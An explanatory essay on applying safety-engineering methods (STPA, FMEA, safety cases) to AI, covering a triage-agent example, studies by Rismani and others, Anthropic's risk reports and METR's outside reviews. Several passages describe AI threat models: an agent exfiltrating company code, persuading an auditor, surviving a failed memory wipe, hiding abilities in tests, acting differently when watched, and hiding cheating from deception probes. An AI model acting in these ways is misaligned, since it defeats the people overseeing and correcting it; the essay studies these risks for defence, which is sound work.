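| Triage nurse | Confirms or overrides the agent's ratings | The agent's rating and its reasons |
| AI agent | Rates patients, assigns doctors, reorders the queue | Symptoms, medical history, recorded vital signs |

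To make the drawing, the hospital has to decide how much power the agent has. The agent is an adviser if the nurse may ignore its ratings, and a controller if managers require her to follow them. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) draws the same distinction for an infection alert for premature babies, treating the alert as a controller once doctors were required to use it. The drawing also shows that, after registration, the agent gets no feedback from the patient unless somebody takes new readings.

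**Find the unsafe control actions.** The engineer takes each command in turn and asks about four ways it could be dangerous. For the command "raise this patient's urgency", the answers might be:

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A patient develops sepsis and keeps a low rating |
| The agent gives it and causes a hazard | It raises so many ratings that the sickest patients wait behind others |
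| The timing or order is wrong | It raises the rating just after the last free doctor starts a long procedure |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A patient recovers but keeps the high rating, which holds others back |

**Trace the scenarios behind them.** Why might a patient with sepsis keep a low rating? The model could simply be wrong, but there are other explanations:

- Nobody has measured the patient since registration. The agent keeps checking the record, finds the same numbers and treats the patient as stable.
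- The agent proposes a higher rating, but the proposal sits unread among the many that the nurse has to confirm.
- The nurse has stopped walking round the waiting room because she thinks the agent is watching. Its designers assumed that she would report any change.

A perfectly accurate model would not help in any of these cases. The hospital needs a rule that staff take readings from every waiting patient at least every half hour, say, and an alarm that goes off when a reading is older than that. A team that worked only on the model would have little reason to think of either.

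### Trying the methods on machine learning

Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University, has led three studies of how hazard analysis methods transfer to machine learning. The earliest, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), is based on interviews with 30 people at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Each heard a short introduction to FMEA and STPA, then imagined using them on a system they had assessed.

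The participants strongly agreed that the methods would bring structure to work that was mostly improvised. They were less sure that their employers would adopt them, because companies judge product teams on launches. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and had spent only about 15 minutes on each method, so their answers are better evidence about the companies than about STPA. Martelaro and colleagues, whose smaller study the paper cites, were more pessimistic. They concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning.

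A year later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA and STPA themselves. *Beyond the ML Model* analysed a typical text-to-image system, which turns a written description into a picture. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists who used such systems and interviewed eight people who built or evaluated them. They then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and an artist's use of the product. They deliberately didn't adapt either method to look for ethical problems.

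Both methods still found ethical problems. For the training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. For example, a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words. Many new words come from marginalised groups, so the finished product could serve artists from those groups badly. STPA also produced 22 entries, which included the filter problem and added problems between teams, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

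That comparison slightly favours STPA, but the same person led both analyses and could carry ideas from one to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they hadn't seen any particular company's process from the inside. Each method took a modest 10 to 12 hours of the lead author's time at each stage, on top of the interviews and workshops.

The 2024 study covered three systems:

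- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis in premature babies
- a learning algorithm, under development in Canada, that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes
- text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards

Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's four steps could be applied to AI, though some had to be interpreted differently. They widened the list of losses to include privacy, comfort and creativity. They also added a kind of scenario rare in older machines, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do and the safeguards don't keep up.

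For the sepsis alert, hazard analysis can identify a danger that an ordinary audit could miss. Even if the model is acceptably accurate and fair, a doctor might misunderstand its alarms and order the wrong test. But the analysis depends on who writes the first list of losses. The researchers listed four: a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and loss of privacy. They left out worse predictions for some groups of babies, even though they wanted the analysis to include ethical harms. They argue that a written list makes omissions visible so that people can object, which is true if those people get to read it.

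Listing losses also can't settle some ethical questions. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis might make the software marginally safer, but it can't settle whether machines should do this at all.

### Inside a frontier AI company

Frontier developers mostly look for dangers through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) asked what a structured method would add. His scenario comes from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, in which a company lets an AI agent run experiments on the company's secret code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a security team can shut the agent down. The danger is that the agent sends the code outside the company.

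Mylius defined the whole company as the system, listed six losses and 18 hazards, and took one loss and one hazard through the remaining steps. He then traced the causes of four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent, the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders, and everyone convinces themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work. In a third, the company's software sends a command to wipe the agent's memory, but a bug prevents the wipe, and nothing checks whether the memory was erased.

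The original sketch had left such factors implicit. Commercial pressure is the clearest example, because no test of the agent would reveal that the people in charge of the off switch might hesitate. But the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius says that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Anyone who reviews a scenario that others have written up is also likely to notice something new. A fair test would have one team use STPA and another brainstorm for the same number of hours. Leveson refers to controlled studies in which STPA found more causes than older techniques, but she helped to invent it, and nobody appears to have run such a comparison on frontier AI.

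The analysis also had no data from a real company, left out testing before deployment, and gave no probabilities. Mylius replies that numbers mean little for events with no precedent. On the effort required, he points to a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is the best evidence here that STPA finds important faults, although the pilot concerned ordinary software.

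The most recent application is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They modelled a generic frontier company whose engineers use an AI coding agent, and used public documents to describe its safeguards. They focused on people losing control of the company's code and infrastructure, whereas Mylius had examined the theft of secrets.

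Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in a written plan and one for studying how ordinary work drifts. The companies' published plans describe several important tasks without assigning them to anyone, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing a deployment. They name someone who may expand a deployment early, but no one with the corresponding power to shrink it. The companies may well have filled these gaps internally, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders can't check.

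STPA showed that an order to stop the agent can come too late because the warning is stuck in a queue or the company's decision procedure is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning could arrive when the new code is already in use. The study of ordinary work added a subtler problem. Reviewers usually read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

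Carlucci and colleagues report that STPA needed little adaptation. They also say that different analysts would probably identify different hazards, and they decline to rank the ones they found because they lack data on how often failures occur. A company with incident records could use them to check and rank the hazards. Until one does, the hazards can suggest good questions to ask a developer, but they should not be read as findings about one.

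Mylius thinks AI could do some of the hazard analysis, because STPA breaks a large task into small steps that people can check. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to propose scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this can skew which dangers people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. It lists hazards such as the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors, or a tampered system description steering the whole analysis.

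These projects show that safety engineering is reaching frontier AI partly through the training network that the long-term risk community built for itself. Mylius did his work on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with roots in that community, and John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, reviewed it. Carlucci and colleagues met through a mentoring programme for alignment research and thank Mylius for his comments. In neither case was a developer analysing its own model.

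### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe thinks that borrowing the methods won't be enough if the field keeps its present idea of safety. His February 2025 policy brief, a response to the International AI Safety Report, focuses largely on definitions. The report defines the safety of an AI system as "avoiding harmful outputs". It defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter, and leaves out the people who use it. Dobbe argues that these definitions always make adjusting the model or filtering its output seem the natural remedy. That may make the model more reliable, but judging whether it makes a hospital safer requires studying the hospital.

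Dobbe also applies what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Physical materials limit what an engineer can build, but software has no such limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that safety-critical services should often use simpler models.

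The argument from context is weaker than the word "oxymoron" suggests. If safety belongs only to whole systems, then no model is safe by itself, just as no bolt or hospital bed is. Developers therefore shouldn't advertise a "safe model", but a system that contains a general-purpose model may still be safe. Dobbe's own example of weather forecasts shows how people can build a safe system around an unreliable source of information. A hospital could do something similar by letting a general-purpose model draft notes that a nurse checks with the patient. The argument from complexity is more troubling, because engineers can't design against behaviour that nobody has thought of. But some systems are less complex than others, so this is a reason for caution in proportion to the stakes.

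Hazard analysis may not work on general-purpose AI. STPA needs a defined system boundary, and several people in the 2022 interviews asked how it would work for a language model with no defined use or hundreds of uses. Rismani and colleagues agreed that this needed more study. When they later analysed text-to-image models, they found "use of the demo" too vague to show which hazards anyone could control, so they had to narrow it to making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard.

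Analysts using STPA also examine how each controller represents the state of the system it controls. An engineer can look up the conditions under which a lander's computer will register a touchdown. But developers told Rismani and colleagues that they had little insight into, or control over, what their models had learned.

STPA has always covered pilots and nurses, whose beliefs nobody can read either, so the opacity of an AI controller is less of an obstacle than it seems. AI is harder to analyze mainly because engineers lack the long experience they have with human error. They know that a tired nurse approves things too quickly, and that her habits won't change overnight. A new model may fail in unfamiliar ways, and an update can replace it in a day while the monitoring stays tuned to the old one, a danger that Carlucci and colleagues identify. A model that deliberately worked around its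 safeguards would be harder still to analyze, though Mylius's scenarios show that an analyst can at least include that possibility.

Analysing each deployment separately partly solves the problem of unbounded use. Both frontier studies did this by choosing one company and one job for the agent. But a developer with thousands of customers can't analyse a hospital waiting room it has never seen, and the hospital would have to do the analysis without being able to look inside the model.

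### Dividing the work

One proposal for sharing the work between disciplines predates today's chatbots. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, who worked at the University of York, described an "AI sandwich" with machine learning in the middle and older kinds of engineering on either side:

| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Safety engineers and experts in the field of use, such as doctors | Identify hazards, turn them into requirements, assemble the safety case |
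| AI and machine learning safety | Machine learning specialists | Collect data, train and test the model, show that it meets the requirements |
| Safety-critical software engineering | Software safety specialists | Set coding standards and check the program for errors |

Requirements pass down to the machine learning specialists, who send evidence back. This arrangement is appealing partly because each group can keep its own vocabulary. For example, what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls avoiding negative side effects corresponds to avoiding hazards, and distributional shift corresponds to what safety engineers at York called robustness.

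McDermid and Jia tested the idea on software that recommends treatment for sepsis. The software learned from hospital records using reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error to maximise a reward. Its recommendations included the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The software recommended such a change for 35 per cent of patients, while doctors had made one for 2.6 per cent.

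At the safety layer, the researchers therefore set a requirement to bring the frequency of dose changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute closer to the doctors' rate. At the machine learning layer, they found that the software's inputs included a patient's current condition but not how far a new dose would differ from the last one, so it could not learn to avoid large jumps. They added that difference to the inputs and penalised large jumps in training. The share of patients with a sudden change fell to 7.87 per cent. Finally, at the software layer, they ran an automatic checker over the program to look for coding errors.

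This is a good example of turning a hazard into something a programmer can fix. But the resulting rate was still three times the doctors' rate, and the test measured doses in old records, not whether patients survived. The example also doesn't show that a systematic analysis would have found the hazard, since it was taken from existing medical knowledge.

McDermid and Jia acknowledged that some problems remained unsolved. Safety standards may allow one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation, while machine learning developers often accept error rates of a few per cent. A classifier that makes ten decisions a second with a 2 per cent error rate makes 720 mistakes an hour. Backup systems can close some of that gap because the standards apply to the whole system. Standards also require stricter engineering for riskier systems, but nobody had worked out how to rank machine learning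 techniques in that way.

The model also assumes that the people in the top two layers can work together. At York they could, because the researchers who wrote the safety requirement could also retrain the software. A hospital that rents a general-purpose AI model from a distant company can write the same kind of requirement but has nobody to send it to. McDermid and Jia suggest a separate monitor for cases where developers can't build a constraint into training. For the triage agent, the monitor could be a short program that alerts a nurse whenever a patient's last reading is more than half an hour old.

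## Have AI developers adopted safety cases?

AI developers have adopted the format of the safety case but little of the outside scrutiny that goes with it in other industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and Anthropic publishes long risk reports with much the same structure. A company that wants to run an oil platform in British waters must first get the regulator to accept its safety case, whereas an outside reviewer of a frontier model sees only what the developer agrees to show and can't delay its release.

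### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company has to show that its new model won't help amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the company wants to show | The model gives an amateur no significant help with a serious cyberattack |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | This version of the model, on the company's own service, with its filters on |
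| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | An amateur would need help with every stage of an attack, and the model can't complete the third stage |
| Evidence | Test results, records, analysis | In 200 attempts, skilled testers never got the model through the third stage |
| Rebuttal | A reason the claim could be false, and the company's answer | The model may have held back in the tests, so the company retrained a copy to try its hardest, and the copy also failed |

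It is easy to leave out of a safety case the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a safety case template, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it rests the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence. A reader has to guess why those particular tests are enough.

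Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, and regulations from 1992 require one for offshore installations. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted safety cases too. The British system mostly sets a goal and leaves each operator to argue how it will meet that goal. The goal is usually to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This approach understandably appealed to people working on AI, where nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be.

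### How the idea reached AI companies

Much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI goes back to two papers from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed using them in both self-regulation and government regulation. It concluded that developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases, but that those for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. The other paper, by Clymer and colleagues, categorized the arguments a developer could make, such as that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe or that the controls around it would prevent one.

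The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research topic the same year. Its staff built on Clymer and colleagues' categories to write the cyberattack template and a sketch for an untrusted agent inside an AI company. Mylius later analysed that sketch with STPA. Anthropic published three sketches of its own. The International AI Safety Report took its definition of a safety case from the two papers.

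Because so few people borrow ideas from safety engineering, mistakes spread easily. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers should read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the suggestion. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers had designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. A safety engineer on the team would have known this history. The suggestion may still be good for AI, because it would give somebody the job of arguing against a release.

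A larger change concerned timing. In engineering, work on a safety case starts when the design does and continues until the system is scrapped. Early AI safety cases mostly covered the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of choices engineers made throughout development. Crash and bird-strike tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer that argues only from its final tests is claiming only that it looked for problems and found none.

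The AI versions also narrowed the list of harms. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. By that standard, the company that supplies the model for a hospital's triage agent could write an acceptable safety case without addressing harm to the hospital's patients. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides.

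### What Anthropic's policy and reports now contain

Anthropic's reports best show how far the practice has come. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

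Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has a section on misalignment that makes eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and then lists reasons they might be wrong. The report covers earlier stages of development than the early sketches did. One sub-claim concerns whether training could have produced hidden misalignment in these particular models, and another part describes a review conducted before employees start using a model. This partly answers the York researchers' complaint about timing.

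The same report shows why a safety case needs upkeep. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons, and retroactively revised its rating of that risk. During the gap, an argument that relied on the filters would have looked as sound on paper as it had before. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but an engineer would ask who was responsible for checking that the filters still worked.

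Anthropic has meanwhile loosened the link between its risk assessments and its decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, objects that version 3 abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company a lot of money, such as strict biological safeguards.

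Anthropic can still choose to stop, and by September 2026 both it and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But a safety case is supposed to be able to block a release. If the policy doesn't say what happens when the argument fails, the people who want to release the model also decide how much a weak argument matters.

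### What happens when outsiders challenge the argument

METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read unredacted drafts and agreed with the conclusion. But in May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that a later report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research.

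The October 2026 review is a good test of what outside reviewers can do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

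They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. The argument from limited ability gets weaker as new models become more capable, whereas a good monitoring system might also work on next year's model. An engineer would normally send a safety case back if they accepted its claim but not most of the argument for it.

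Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes after the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's internal report. They could therefore judge whether the argument followed from the evidence presented, but not whether Anthropic had chosen that evidence fairly.

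METR's access has improved since it began that review. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Two documents from November show how useful the new access is. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

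METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Nobody has shown that the review caused this. Still, the disagreement was about whether the models had crossed a threshold in the policy, which is the kind of question an outside challenger should argue about.

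Not everyone thinks METR is the right challenger. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses the social ties and works from a building that also hosts some staff from AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

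The reviews since May are fairly good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but they don't address the point about power. When Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies, he compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. METR lacks those supervisors' legal authority and works under an agreement with the company it is examining.

Outside review of the other developers is at an earlier stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would lose control of AI agents used inside the companies. The assessment applied the same method to all four competitors, with few important redactions, but participation was voluntary.

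### Are safety engineers missing from the room?

In 2026 a practising safety engineer, who has designed safety cases and attended police-led investigations of accident sites, complained that frontier AI developers hardly use safety engineering. Some AI organisations the engineer had talked to were very doubtful that it applied to their work. The engineer argued that tests and published policies are useful but do not amount to assurance, just as it would be absurd to license a nuclear reactor because the builder's own team had tested it thoroughly. The engineer wanted to know who has the authority to halt a deployment, what evidence a release requires, and what happens to people who object when there is commercial pressure to launch.

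The UK institute's sketches, Anthropic's numbered claims and the STPA studies of frontier companies all borrow from safety engineering, so the complaint goes too far if it means that nobody has tried. The engineer admits that it rests on one person's experience and that of colleagues. But the complaint is right about authority, because the published plans that Carlucci and colleagues studied do not name anyone with the power to cut back a deployment.

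A panel in Seoul that July suggests AI researchers are becoming more receptive. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the organiser, FAR.AI, a research group, describes a one-day workshop attended by nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments. The workshop opened with a discussion of why models that beat people on most benchmarks still fail in ordinary use.

Stephan Rabanser of Princeton pointed out that the aviation, nuclear and car industries never certify a system on a single accuracy score. He proposed judging AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. By his measurements, accuracy has risen steadily over recent generations of models, while reliability has barely changed. Models now handle broken software tools well, but rewording a request can still cause errors. For example, a triage agent could give two patients with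 the same chest pain different ratings because one of them called it "pressure".

Adam Gleave, of FAR.AI, wanted everyone to adopt a technical standard that would give people more than 99 per cent confidence that a system is safe. He said that there are benchmarks for how well a model writes code but none for how often it will delete a company's live database. His plan was to build systems from parts that engineers can test separately, state safety properties in advance, and examine the inner workings of models as well as their answers.

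This sounds much like what the engineer was asking for, but it differs in two ways. First, the panel was mainly about reliability, and a reliable system can still be unsafe. Gleave's first principle, making the case for the whole from separately tested parts, is also the one Leveson's followers would dispute, since every part can pass its test in an accident like the lander's. Second, none of the three panellists spoke as a safety engineer. They were AI researchers who had looked at aviation and liked its approach. The panel is therefore evidence that the field wants engineering standards, but it doesn't answer the engineer's question about who is involved.

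The York researchers are also concerned that Hilton and colleagues, in another paper on AI safety cases, imply that arguments about a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that more capable systems are more likely to need a safe organisation around them.

### How a safety case can mislead

A team that must argue that its product is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised AI safety cases along these lines, saying that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence from the start of development onwards. That is a fair description of good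 practice, but Greenblatt is concerned about what companies will do under pressure.

The rebuttal is supposed to protect against this bias, and it works best when someone else writes it. Anthropic itself wrote the list of limitations in its August report. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, although Claude is the family of models being assessed. That review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it would be the least trustworthy one in the document if the models were misaligned.

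In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks that checking a company's "safety case" is backwards, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra wants investigators instead to come up with their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, test them, and publish enough evidence for outsiders to reach their own conclusions. This would reduce the bias, because the company would no longer choose the questions. The November assessment shows how hard it is to publish enough evidence, since its readers couldn't see most of what had persuaded METR.

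Failure rates are another weakness. A safety case for a machine can often cite one. The main claims in Anthropic's report come with words:

| Claim, in simplified form | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities that they hide | "unlikely" |
| The models have severe misalignment that shows up across situations and that nobody has found | "very unlikely" |
| Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment of that kind | "somewhat likely" |

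If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 per cent, the chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards wouldn't contain is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. With 5 and 50 per cent, it is 2.5 per cent. Neither would be a small chance of catastrophe, so the overall rating of "low" must depend heavily on the models not being capable enough to cause one. This fits METR's reading of the report.

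The multiplication also assumes that the claims fail independently, and they probably wouldn't. A model that was good at hiding its abilities could pass the alignment tests and get past the monitors, so if the first claim is wrong, the other two become much weaker. FAR.AI's testers have seen a version of this problem in practice. They now rarely break through all the defences of a leading company's model, but they often find that all but one of the layers have failed.

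Testing can't easily supply the missing rates. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

To show that an agent deletes a database in no more than one task in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 realistic tasks without a single deletion. To show that it meets the standard McDermid and Jia cite, one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the company would need 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous running. A new version of the model might behave differently, so the company would have to start counting again. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by using their knowledge of how they designed each part, which AI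 developers mostly lack. Gleave's 99 per cent is also incomplete without a failure rate. No airline would accept it if it means that one certified system in a hundred may be unsafe.

The last problem, which has no close parallel in aircraft or reactors, is that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. At the Seoul workshop, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan described experiments that compared how often models follow instructions when they think someone is watching and when they think nobody is. The gap was wide, and it grew as the stated chance of being watched rose. The percentages in a safety case may therefore describe only how a model behaves during safety tests.

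Examining a model's internal activity helps somewhat. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI reported on training models with a penalty whenever a probe of that activity detected deception. Increasing the penalty mostly taught the models to hide their cheating, either by justifying it or by changing the activity the probe measured, but at some settings the training produced honest work. A company that cites a probe that found no deception therefore also needs to say whether it trained the model against that probe.

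A test can also mislead when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Noam Brown of OpenAI showed that GPT-5.5 scored 82 per cent on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor scored 79, but this gap badly understated the improvement because the older model had reasoned for longer. The newest models continue to improve past tens of millions of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of reasoning. A model could therefore look harmless on a test that allows little reasoning and be dangerous when someone pays for more.

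This most affects the argument from inability, which developers have found easiest to make. That argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, and could not establish an upper limit from the tests. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

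## What have joint conferences and workshops achieved?

Researchers from all four communities have met at joint conferences and workshops and, since July 2026, have published in the same proceedings. But it is hard to find a paper, benchmark or standard that exists because of one of these meetings. The workshops for engineers and AI researchers seem to have stayed small, and an ambitious map of the field that developed alongside them has probably stalled. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which runs the broadest of the meetings, has held only two conferences, so it has had little time to produce results.

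### Workshops for engineers and AI researchers

Three series of workshops have tried to bring together AI research and safety engineering. SafeAI meets at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI, two of the large general conferences on AI. WAISE meets at SAFECOMP, a conference for safety engineers.

The organisers of SafeAI want to treat AI and safety engineering as parts of "a larger whole". Their call for papers lists 18 topics. Four, including reward hacking, come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Others are routine engineering topics, such as certification and monitoring a system while it runs. They also ask for work on legal liability, AGI, and whether a machine will let people interrupt it.

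It is easy to write a broad call for papers, so the submissions are better evidence of what a workshop achieved. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 meeting in Jeju, South Korea. The meeting's ten organisers included John McDermid of York, who had co-written the "AI sandwich" proposal, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. They recruited 41 reviewers, including some from Audi, BMW, Thales and NASA but none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They received 11 papers and accepted eight.

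Judging by their titles, three of the eight papers apply an engineering idea to machine learning. One uses N-version design, in which several separately built versions of a component run together so that one can correct for another's mistake, in self-driving cars. Another protects image models against soft errors, the brief hardware faults that can flip a stored bit. The third proposes a way to assess the safety of deep learning systems. The other five cover privacy, noisy labels, attacks on models, and the detection of unusual or machine-written text. None of the eight is about fairness or loss of control, although the organisers had asked about ethics and very general systems. An invited speaker on disability and AI policy came closest to the ethics community's concerns.

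The format was good because each session had a discussant who criticised the papers before a general debate, so at least one person had to read outside their own project. But eight is very few compared with the 580 safety papers Silva counted at ten conferences that year.

### The unfinished map

A larger project began at the 2019 AISafety workshop. *AI Safety Landscape*, by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, set out a plan to map the knowledge that people across AI safety generally accept, with its subfields, practices and gaps. The project's eight leaders came from France's atomic energy commission, Lockheed Martin, the Future of Life Institute, the University of York and four other universities. They hoped the map would grow into a "body of knowledge", the reference that sets out what a competent practitioner in an established profession should know.

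They wanted to align it with three existing schemes, from the Future of Life Institute, York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, and DeepMind. Between them, these schemes used "assurance" in both of the conflicting senses that Ward complained about a few months later. A table translating one community's terms into another's would have been useful, and the project's list included "ontology and terminology mappings".

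At a second workshop in February 2020, at Bloomberg's offices, the participants disagreed about whether the map should include AGI. One reason to include it was that existing systems already had versions of some AGI problems, such as the difficulty of getting a machine to follow human values or explain itself. But AGI was hypothetical, and some of its problems would appear only in much more powerful systems, so including them might not yet help engineers and regulators. That objection was reasonable in 2020, but it is weaker now that analysts apply STPA to the possibility of an AI agent escaping a company's control.

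The participants also couldn't decide where to put ethics. They considered giving it its own category, or widening the top category to cover everything that makes a system trustworthy. Engineers could ignore a separate ethics category, but if the map treated ethics as one more property of a system, it would have no obvious place for the question of whether anyone should build the system. They noticed too that the draft had nothing on policy and governance, even though the map was partly intended for regulators.

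They also hadn't decided what form the resource would take. It might be a wiki, or an interactive tool that rearranged itself for different users. The intended users included researchers, engineers, regulators, journalists and the general public. People from more than a dozen organisations promised to contribute. The leaders planned to produce a specification within a couple of months and hold another workshop at a conference in Japan that summer, but the pandemic delayed the conference until January 2021.

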